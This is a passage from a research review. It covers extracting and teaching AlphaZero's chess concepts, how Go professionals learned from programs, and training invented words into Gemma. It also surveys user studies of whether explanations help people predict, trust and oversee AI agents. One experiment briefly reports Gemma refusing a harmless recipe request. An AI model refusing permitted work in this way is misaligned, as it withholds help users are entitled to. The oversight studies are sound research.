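Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations at step t of the preferred and rejected lines, and T is the number of steps. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and minimising it sets most of them to zero. An all-zero v would satisfy the inequalities, so the calculation also needs a rule to exclude it, such as a minimum gap between the two sides. If one activation is higher on the preferred line than on the rejected line at every step, while all the others are higher at some steps and lower at others, then a v with 1 for that activation and 0 for the rest satisfies the inequalities.

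The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece. They skipped pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because its choice between them may have been arbitrary. They also added rejected lines that branch off later from the preferred one, so that a single v had to satisfy more conditions.

To find advanced concepts, they started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. They searched two late layers in which AlphaZero's games seemed to contain something human games lack. In one of these layers, activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for grandmasters' games. This difference is only a hint that AlphaZero uses concepts humans lack, because an extra direction need not be a useful concept.

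### Is it teachable, and is it new?

That layer has 16,384 activations, and a few lines of play give far fewer inequalities, so many vectors will fit one position by coincidence and be useless anywhere else. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, which a learner can apply to new problems. They therefore tested whether each candidate vector could help a weaker player.

The weaker player was an earlier version of AlphaZero. For each candidate, the researchers collected other positions in which the same v scored the preferred line higher at every step. They chose the latest version that agreed with the final AlphaZero's move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They then trained this student on some of the positions by minimising

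Σ KL(π_teacher(x), π_student(x))

which brings the student's move probabilities in each position x closer to the teacher's. Finally, they counted how often the two agreed on positions the student had not seen. For comparison, they trained another copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. With the concepts that remained, students learned much faster from the selected positions than from random ones. After 50 passes through a small set, they reached a level that took AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. However, students taught with the selected positions also improved more on random positions, so the selected positions may have been better chess lessons in general, as well as examples of one idea.

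A second test asked whether the concept was new to people. The researchers tried to rebuild v from k directions that are common in human games, then from k directions that are common in AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²

where uᵢʰ are the human directions, uᵢᵃ are AlphaZero's, and β and γ are the best-fitting weights. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first test and 17 or 18 would pass both.

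"New" has a narrow meaning here because the score compares how AlphaZero's network represents two collections of games. An idea could therefore count as new even if a grandmaster knows it well but rarely gets to play it. Schut and colleagues accept that a concept they count as new may be closely related to familiar ones, such as sacrificing a piece for a long-term advantage.

### Four grandmasters

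The four grandmasters had all won world championship titles. Each studied three or four concepts, different for each player. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first or last phase at random. They never named or described a concept to the players. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

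| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

(The journal version gives the last score as 7 of 15, but the gain of 6 percentage points printed beside it matches 7 of 16.) Together, the players went from 13 correct answers to 24.

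One player solved none of the four puzzles for a concept before the lesson and two of four new ones after it. In one of the first puzzles, this player moved a bishop to e3, a natural move that brings out a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero instead moved the bishop to g5, inviting Black to attack it by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but Black's king is less protected. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This is normally a bad trade, but here White is better because the Black pawn is on h6, and would be losing if it were still on h7.

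In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn sacrifice right in front of its own king. The grandmaster missed this too, and after seeing the solution, called the queen move useful and the plan "not natural". Schut and colleagues loosely describe the concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses to improve the placement of one's own pieces. They concede that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common, so if the grandmaster did learn the concept, it was without a definition from anyone.

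For two concepts, players solved fewer puzzles after the lessons than before. The lessons may have made players worse at the puzzles, since Schut and colleagues mention overthinking as a possible influence on the scores. But the later puzzles may also have been harder.

### How much the grandmaster study shows

Puzzles differ in difficulty, which is a problem for the whole study. Random assignment prevents a consistent bias, but with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, a player may well get an easier set the second time. Of the 13 concepts, the players improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. If improvement and decline were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be improvements about 5% of the time.

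Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error looks too small. Scores change by whole puzzles, so any set of eight rises, three ties and two falls with this average has a standard error of at least 0.3. A standard error of 0.12 would make chance a very unlikely explanation for the gain. With the larger standard error, the gain may still be real, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

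The study also does not show that the players learned these particular concepts. The experiment with the weaker network included a control, a student trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied unrelated puzzles for comparison. The players may have improved because the lesson taught them to look for strange, patient moves of any kind, or because the first round warmed them up. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the first possibility but argue that players this good already look for such moves.

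The scoring also measures agreement with AlphaZero, so a player who found a different strong move got no credit. A player who had learned to guess AlphaZero's style would have gained points without understanding why the moves work. The researchers call the study a proof of concept. It shows that top players can agree with AlphaZero more often after a short lesson without words, but not how much of the improvement came from the examples and how much from practice.

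### What Go players learned from programs

Go offers far more data, because professionals have been studying with superhuman programs for years. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid to surround territory. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and its 37th move in the second game became famous. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, as saying the move was so shocking because Go players learn to make this kind of move only on the third or fourth line from the edge, and AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Some people thought the operator had made a mistake. According to Silver, the move is now part of what Go players know.

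*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) examines 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. A program estimated each player's chance of winning after the actual move and after the move the program would have chosen. Professionals' moves became significantly better after superhuman programs arrived. Moves that nobody had played before also became more common and were more often good.

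The review *Computers and chess masters* reports that the quality of individual decisions was fairly stable until a strong free program came out in early 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at a gain of about two points in less than two years, with larger gains for younger players. The review also describes a natural experiment in which Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the program, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This is the best evidence that the programs caused the improvement, although army life may also have left less time for other kinds of practice.

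Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured the style of play instead of its quality. They treat groups of stones and contested areas as points in a network. To estimate how strongly two points are linked, they add a stone at random and use the program KataGo to see whether the expected ownership of both changes. Links are stronger when the two are close together. The "strategic tension" of a position is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths, a number that grows when many parts of the board depend on one another. For example, four groups that form two separate pairs, each with a link of strength 1, have a tension of 1, but the tension is 3 if all four are linked to one another at that strength.

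Cerioli and colleagues added up the average tension over the first 200 moves of professional games from 1980 to 2026, using about 150 games for each four-year period. Tension rose over time, and a straight-line fit across the periods had an R² of 0.643 (p = 0.002). The trend is therefore unlikely to be chance, but these figures don't measure how large it is.

The timing makes the title's claim doubtful. Tension was fairly flat until 2007, began to rise in 2008, and peaked between 2016 and 2019. The researchers connect the early rise to programs such as Crazy Stone, but professionals had less reason to learn from them, since no program beat a top professional until 2016. Something else may have started the trend, and AlphaGo may have strengthened it. Cerioli and colleagues rule out the explanation that tension rises whenever players improve. Among amateurs, it falls steadily with skill because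 beginners crowd their stones into messy local fights.

### Copying a move and acquiring a concept

A player can copy a program's move without knowing why it works. A player who has learned the concept behind the move can also use it in a new position and recognise when it would fail. We can't tell from most of the evidence from Go whether players have learned concepts or only copied moves.

*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that since 2017 human players have chosen the same moves as a program like AlphaGo Zero much more often, and raises the possibility that people copy the program's solutions and keep them. Copying is easiest in the opening, where the same patterns recur. According to Silver, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the standard sequences that people play in the corners, then replaced some of them with its own, which top players now study. A player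 can memorise these sequences. The increase in new moves doesn't rule out copying, because a move that no human had played before may still have come from a program.

Positions in the middle of the game rarely repeat, so improvement there is better evidence that players have learned a concept than improvement in the opening, which they can memorise. Cerioli and colleagues found more tension in the middle of recent games than in games before 2016. But a memorised opening could lead to a more complicated middle game even if the player had learned nothing else. In evenly balanced positions, professionals' error rates rise steadily late in the middle game, while the programs' seem to stay low. Professionals may therefore have learned more about reaching complicated positions than about playing them.

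The players also haven't picked up every habit of computer play. In tournaments between programs of mixed strength, moves tend to be further from the previous move and nearer the edge than in human games. Since 2016, professionals' moves have shifted slightly closer to the previous move and further from the edge. This suggests that professionals aren't copying everything the programs do, but it doesn't show which ideas they have learned.

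Go players get both examples and practice by reviewing their games with a program for years, trying moves and seeing its replies. They also discuss what they find with other players. The army comparison suggests that access to a program mattered, but it doesn't show which part of this training helped. Schut and colleagues suggest adding some of this training to their own lessons by letting grandmasters play their preferred moves against AlphaZero to find out why it didn't choose them.

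### Inventing a word

Been Kim, who worked on the grandmaster study, has also proposed naming machine concepts. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that models' concepts differ from people's, so familiar words can mislead. If researchers find a neuron that responds to positive reviews and call it a "sentiment neuron", they may assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment. A new word would remind them that they still have to find out what the neuron tracks.

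Hewitt and colleagues argue that a short word is easier to use and to combine with others than a long description in ordinary English, even if such a description would always work. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house every time we mentioned one, and we couldn't form "houseboat". They also disagree that models will come to share our concepts as they improve, because they think superhuman systems will probably have more concepts that we lack.

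Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. A model represents each word by a list of numbers called an embedding, and the researchers train only the embedding E of the new word:

minimise over E the average of L(x, y_c, y_r)

where x is a prompt containing the word, y_c is a response that shows the concept, y_r is one that doesn't, and the loss L is lower when the model favours y_c. The rest of the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before whenever a prompt leaves the word out.

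In two of their experiments, they taught the model Gemma new words for human concepts. One word made Gemma much better at writing answers of a requested length, and another made its answers more varied. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. The second word greatly increased that chance.

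The third experiment went in the other direction, from the model to people. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained a new word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The word was meant to stand for "good" as Gemma understands it. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to answers to requests for something "extremely" good in this sense, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good. This difference is modest, and the plain English word might have worked as well. The most informative result was Gemma's response to a request for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" good. It refused to give one, which fits its habit of scoring refusals low. A person can learn about this habit by reading the answer, and the new word is useful mainly because it lets people request such answers.

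### Asking the model what the word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained new words for seven simple concepts, using 2,100 examples for each, and asked Gemma to define them. They tested each definition by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word and measuring whether Gemma's answers changed in the same way. A score of 0% means the answers were no different from usual, and 100% means they matched the training examples. For the concept of short answers, 0% corresponds to about 787 words and 100% to about 90.

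| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 25% |

A stronger model wrote the long descriptions by summarising Gemma's answers to a dozen questions about each word. On average, these descriptions worked almost as well as the words themselves, so Gemma could often describe in English what it had learned only from examples.

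But a description that works on a model may still mislead a person. In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word trained on one-sentence answers. Few people would know what "a lack answer" is, yet asking for one cut Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the answers of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms".

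The description for wrong answers, which got the highest score in the table, has a similar problem. It specifies replies that are often a single random word or a string of random characters. Such replies are wrong, but the training examples were deliberately incorrect answers, not the gibberish a reader of the description would expect. The test measures whether a description changes the model's behaviour, so it can't detect this kind of misunderstanding.

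The follow-up also compared new words with examples placed directly in the prompt. For short answers, five examples succeeded 92% of the time and a new word 74%. The new word did better for a concept with no everyday name, namely answers that get a higher probability from a stronger model, succeeding 67% of the time compared with 28% for the examples. But the new word got its meaning from a much larger set of examples during training, so the comparison is mostly between two ways of learning from examples.

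Neither paper on new words tested whether people learned anything. A person could use the word for "more probable answers" to get better results without knowing what those answers have in common. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it, and they expect new words to help most when the concept is just beyond what the learner already knows.

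A larger version of the grandmaster study could test whether naming a concept helps players more than examples alone. One group of strong players would study AlphaZero's puzzles with an invented name for each concept, a second would study the same puzzles without names, and a third would spend the same time on unrelated puzzles. All three would then solve the same new positions. Any advantage of the first group over the second would be due to the names, and any advantage of the second over the third would be due to the examples. If all three groups improved equally, the most likely explanation would be practice.

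## Whether explanations help people predict and correct an agent

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves were experts with plenty of reason to learn from it. Many people who need an explanation, such as a warehouse worker deciding whether to stop a robot, know less and have less time. Experiments that test whether explanations help them are fairly rare. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement-learning agents, only 16 of which included a user study.

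### Measuring what people gain

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should test what people can do with an explanation, as well as asking what they think of it. An explanation may help with one task and not with another, so each outcome needs its own test:

- **Predicting the next action:** a person sees a new situation and says what the agent will do.
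- **Choosing the better agent:** a person compares two agents and picks the one that will perform better.
- **Spotting a fault:** a person identifies what makes the agent fail.
- **Correcting a fault:** a person overrules or changes the agent, and the result improves.
- **Feeling satisfied:** a person rates how clear, useful or trustworthy the explanation seems.

Simulatability is how well a person can predict an agent's behaviour. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, measure the benefit of an explanation as

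gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

In the earlier door example, a person who always guesses "go" is right 60% of the time. Telling them that the agent goes only when it has a key raises this to 90%, and telling them the full rule raises it to 100%. But an explanation based on the light, which the agent ignores, still raises it to 82%, so a gain in accuracy doesn't show that an explanation is faithful.

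The gain also depends on the test cases. If every door in the test is unlocked, guessing "go" is always right, while predictions based on the explanation about the key are right only half the time, so the same explanation has a gain of −50 points.

### Two early experiments

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested 124 people with no background in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to choose one of four areas to attack. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted its choice and then saw what it did. One group also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the network's output. Another saw bars showing how much of each type of reward, such as reward for destroying an enemy fort, the agent expected from each action. A third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

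Afterwards, everyone described how the agent made its decisions. People who had seen both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than people who had seen neither (p = 0.005). The evidence was stronger for the bars (p = 0.012) than for the maps (p = 0.086). Only eight people spotted a fault in the agent, all of them with help from the bars. The agent had sometimes attacked its own side at random during training, and it still expected penalties for this after the random attacks had stopped.

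Better descriptions did not lead to consistently better predictions. No group improved over the 14 decisions, and on three of those decisions the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, recruited 133 people online to study three agents that played Pacman. One had trained on the ordinary score, one only on eating power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts. Participants watched a short video of each agent, built around five moments of play. For about half the participants, the researchers picked these moments at random. For the rest, an algorithm picked varied moments in which the choice of action mattered most, measured by

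importance = Q(s, best action) − Q(s, second-best action)

where Q is the total reward the agent expects. Half of each group also saw saliency maps laid over the video, which made four conditions in all.

Without saliency maps, people who saw the important moments chose the better agent in an average of 2.1 of 3 comparisons. People who saw random moments averaged 1.63, barely above the 1.5 expected from guessing. The important moments also helped people identify which objects mattered to each agent, with an average score of 2.5, compared with 1.5 for random moments. Adding the maps did not significantly improve performance on either task. People who had the maps mentioned them, on average, in fewer than one of their three written justifications for each task.

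### Stories drawn from saliency maps

Researchers can also read too much into saliency maps. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about agents that researchers had based on these maps. Only three came with further experimental evidence. In all 46, the researchers took the highlighted areas to be what the agent was focusing on. Anderson and colleagues described the maps to their participants similarly, as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall".

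A typical saliency method blurs or covers part of the image and measures how much the network's output changes. The game may never be able to produce the altered image. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the state of the game and checked whether people's interpretations of the saliency maps still held.

Tests in Breakout cast doubt on the popular idea that the agent learns to aim for a tunnel through the wall of bricks, which lets the ball bounce around behind it. Saliency maps seem to support this idea because they often highlight the tunnel. If the idea were right, moving the bricks sideways should move the highlight with them. But the highlight faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern.

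In Amidar, a game similar to Pacman, the maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player. When Atrey and colleagues changed the score in four different ways, the agent's performance fell by different amounts but the maps hardly changed, so they gave little indication of how the score affected the agent. Measurements also showed no substantial relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and how strongly the maps highlighted it, although the maps had seemed to highlight closer enemies more.

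These tests covered one type of agent in two games. The Breakout test also measured only the maps, so the agent may still aim for tunnels in some positions. Still, the tests show that a saliency map is weak evidence for this kind of explanation. Delfosse and colleagues' Pong agents are a clearer case of a misleading map, because highlighting the ball hid how much the agents relied on the opponent's paddle.

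### Newer studies

Towers and colleagues trained agents to pursue four goals in Ms. Pacman: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked them to identify the goal. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
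| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

This supports Huber and colleagues' finding that watching well-chosen behaviour helps more than seeing a saliency map. When people saw the maps, their most common answer was wrong for all four goals. The study had no condition without an explanation, so we can't calculate how much the explanations helped. People's own ratings were unreliable. They rated their understanding of the sentence almost as highly as their understanding of the video, and when they were "very confident" in an answer based on the sentence, they were right only 20.8% of the time.

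*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) found that an agent's expectations can help people identify why it failed. The researchers trained agents to follow a recipe in a fixed grid world, then moved, removed or blocked an object so that the agents failed. All 70 participants saw snapshots and a video of the failure, and the video revealed none of the agent's internal variables. About half also saw generated images of what the agent would have needed to see to act correctly. This group identified the cause in 64.9% of cases, compared with 26.5% for the others.

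This is a large improvement in spotting faults, but the task suited the explanation well. People could often find the answer by comparing the expected scene with the real one, and the researchers had deliberately made the agents brittle, so each failure had a single visible cause.

Explanations can also improve predictions of an agent's next action. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people made these predictions before and after reading an explanation. Explanations written by a language model made their predictions significantly more accurate, and the study found no significant difference between these and explanations by human experts. The participants started with no knowledge of how the agent behaved, so they had a lot of room to improve.

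The gain was much smaller when Hong and Roth asked 28 people to predict how the language model GPT-4 would answer a yes-or-no question. The participants saw its answer to a related question, then its explanation of that answer. After they read the explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some people switched from a right prediction to a wrong one because of a plausible but irrelevant detail in the explanation. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

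Hong and Roth also used language models in place of human participants. The average gains were 15 to 32 points, but the model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. An explanation that helps a language model predict an agent may therefore not help a person much. The same caution applies to the audits with natural language autoencoders, because the auditor was an AI agent.

### Why a correct explanation can fail

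Anderson and colleagues chose not to simplify their explanations, which covered every input and output of the agent. This seems to have overwhelmed people. At every decision, showing people both the maps and the bars added more time than the sum of what each added alone. People who saw both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. Some people without explanations predicted correctly by assuming the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health.

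More variables also mean more interactions to keep track of. In the door example, a person has to remember that the key matters only when the door is locked. With ten such variables, even an accurate list of rules could be too much to apply in the few seconds available.

An explanation can also have the wrong level of detail for the question. "Pacman will move left" may be accurate, but it does not explain whether Pacman is moving to eat a dot or to escape a ghost. Knowing that the agent's goal is to survive may not be enough to predict which way it will turn. A policy graph has a similar limitation, because its predicates fix the level of detail before anyone asks a question.

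Other explanations require background knowledge. When Towers and colleagues showed people the rewards an agent expected, people correctly identified the agent that was trying to lose a life in 50.5% of cases. It was the only agent that expected negative rewards, so people could recognize it by the sign alone. To tell the other three apart, people had to know how often each goal produced a reward, and they did little better than guessing.

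People also use their own idea of sensible behaviour to predict what an agent will do. At one point in Anderson and colleagues' game, the agent attacked an enemy fort instead of a tank that threatened a friend, and 77% of participants failed to predict this. Most of those who predicted it correctly had seen the reward bars.

### Trust and overreliance

An explanation can raise trust without improving understanding. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display for an agent that operates a computer. The display listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

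Overreliance means accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most participants to solve. Each of the five conditions had 25 participants, and each participant judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong. The rates for wrong answers below are calculated from other figures in the paper.

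| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Full written reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their results only partly support this. The one-sided argument led people to accept more wrong answers, but it increased acceptance of right answers by more. Presenting arguments on both sides seems the best way to reduce overreliance, but each row is based on only about 200 judgements, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

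Explanations can also reduce overreliance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with help from an AI system. When the system gave only its answer, people were right 48.5% of the time and avoided 27.5% of its mistakes. With explanations written by a language model, these figures rose to 72.5% and 47.5%. One possible reason for the better result is that an LSAT question usually contains the information needed to check an argument, while a physics problem requires knowledge that the reader may lack. Even with explanations, people followed the AI system in more than half of the cases where it was wrong.

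### Asking follow-up questions

If an explanation has the wrong amount of detail or leaves something out, letting people ask for more might help. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a system that does this with video. A user chooses from drop-down menus to describe a situation, such as a car starting in lane 1 behind another car and finishing in lane 4, and the system finds matching clips of the agent. In a test, 40 people recruited online correctly matched queries to clips or descriptions about 90% of the time on four of six questions, so the menus were usable without training in logic.

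In a second test, 13 graduate students tried to find a fault in an agent. The agent normally drove safely, but it tried to hit other cars whenever it was in lane 2 and just above another car on the screen. After watching two clips, the students suggested what might trigger this behavior. Eight then used queries to test their ideas, while five watched clips selected by the type of algorithm that Huber and colleagues used. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average score rose from 1.0 to 1.88 with queries and fell from 2.0 to 1.4 with the selected clips.

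The scoring biased the comparison in favor of queries. At first, a student could earn 2 points by including the right trigger among several guesses, but the final answer allowed only one guess, so a score of 2 was no longer possible. Three of the five students with selected clips had started with exactly 2 points. Four of the eight students with queries and one of the five without them gave the exact trigger in their final answer, but the groups are too small to rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

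How the students worked is more informative. Four students with selected clips included the right trigger in their first guesses, but three later abandoned it, and several complained that they couldn't find clips to test their ideas. They had watched more clips on average than the students with queries, 47 compared with 30, so the number of examples wasn't the problem. One student with queries tested the right idea by also looking for clips that could have proved it wrong, in which the car was above another car but in a different lane.

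But people don't always look for evidence against their own ideas. Another student who could make queries became more confident in an answer that was only partly right. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar problem among 36 people who oversaw AI agents writing code. They could run tests and inspect the results, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. An interactive explanation may therefore need to suggest questions as well as answer them.

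There is much less evidence about whether people can correct an agent once they know something is wrong. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate computers. The choice of method had more effect on how often users encountered problematic actions than on their ability to correct them.
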